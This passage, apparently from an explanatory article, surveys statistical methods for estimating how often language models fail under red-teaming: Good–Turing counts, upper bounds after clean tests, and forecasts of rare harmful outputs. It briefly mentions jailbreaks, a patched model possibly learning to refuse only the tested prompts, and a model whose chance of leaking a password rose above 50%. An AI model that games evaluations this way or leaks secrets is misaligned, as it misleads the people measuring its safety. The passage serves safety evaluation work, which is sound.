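Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code that no other input reached. The example has three such inputs, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's median error in estimating the chance of reaching new code was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who stopped when the estimate fell below a set threshold would waste seven times as much time with Good–Turing as with theirs. On four programs with real bugs, both methods greatly overestimated the risk.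 The average error was 124 to 3,557 times the true risk for Good–Turing and 38 to 348 times for the new method.

A red team that counts failures directly avoids the first problem but not the second. If one jailbreak reveals 15 new failures in a single conversation, the analyst should count that conversation as one encounter, not 15.

The estimate can also be too low when the search adapts. Some fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and build later inputs from them, which changes the chance of a discovery as testing goes on. The Reset estimator, an existing correction for this, gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on average in each of the eight programs. Red-teamers who build on successful attacks also change what they are sampling.

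### When testers find nothing

If a test produces no failures, s is zero and so is the Good–Turing estimate, however small the test was. Kaur's calculations are more useful. A model that misbehaves on 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of producing no harmful output in a test of 520 prompts. After such a result, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

Kaur also connects the size of the test to how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks a given harm rate and half that rate are equally likely. A test with no failures then has to lower the odds on the higher rate to 1:100. That takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

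These figures assume independent prompts. If a test consists of groups of 25 similar prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run a single trial, though it can still be informative. If such a campaign would find a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding none cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. To know those percentages, a team has to test its methods on models that it already knows to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur says almost no laboratory reports such a test.

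A test that finds no failures is evidence only about the version tested. Rerunning the same 520 prompts on a patched version gives new evidence only if the developer did not use them to make the patch. Otherwise the model may have learned to refuse only those prompts.

### Forecasting from near misses

Most tests record one answer per prompt, so they miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

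Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast what will happen at a larger scale. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, P, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log P)

One forecasting method ranks the test queries by score and records the fraction that reaches each of the ten highest scores. The logarithm of this fraction often falls in a straight line as the score rises, so the method fits a line to the ten points and extends it to the score that only one query in, say, 100,000 should exceed. This forecasts the elicitation probability of the worst query among 100,000, even if no test query produced the behaviour.

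In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the misuse settings tested, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The method also forecasts the chance of at least one bad output over a whole deployment, which can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a bad output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

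The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that it fails badly when users send a rare kind of query that the test lacks. They also used it on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

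Their results also show why a changed model needs a new forecast: fine-tuning can alter the pattern of the highest scores. In one set of prompts, the forecast for a small model was too low by a factor of about 60. After 200 steps of training to make the model's worst failures more predictable, the forecast was within a factor of two. But a more accurate forecast does not mean a safer model. In another experiment, training without a safeguard made the forecasts more accurate while raising the highest chance of leaking a password from about 11% to over 50%.

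A developer needs new queries to forecast failures in a patched version if the patch targeted the ten highest-scoring old ones. The forecast depends only on those ten scores, so rescoring the old queries on the patched version would lower it sharply even if similar untested queries were as dangerous as before.

Angell and colleagues measure elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, while matching its results. They sample from a version of the model they deliberately made less safe, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely it is in the original model. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to attack the model, could change the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

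### Which question each method answers

| Method | Question | What a changed model does to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| N-mixture model or two lists | How many distinct failures does this version contain? | The total is usually too high, and can be infinite after patching |
| Bishop and Bloomfield's limit | How high could the failure rate be, given the number of faults and the amount of use? | An overestimated total makes the limit too loose, and new failures can break it |
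| Good–Turing | How likely is the next encounter to show an unseen failure? | Pooling reports from several versions can make the estimate too high or too low |
| Kaur's limit for a clean test | How common could the harm be if the test found none? | The limit does not carry over, and prompts used for the patch are no longer a fair test |
| Jones and colleagues' forecast | How dangerous will the worst of many future queries be? | The forecast needs new scores, from queries that the developer did not use for the patch |
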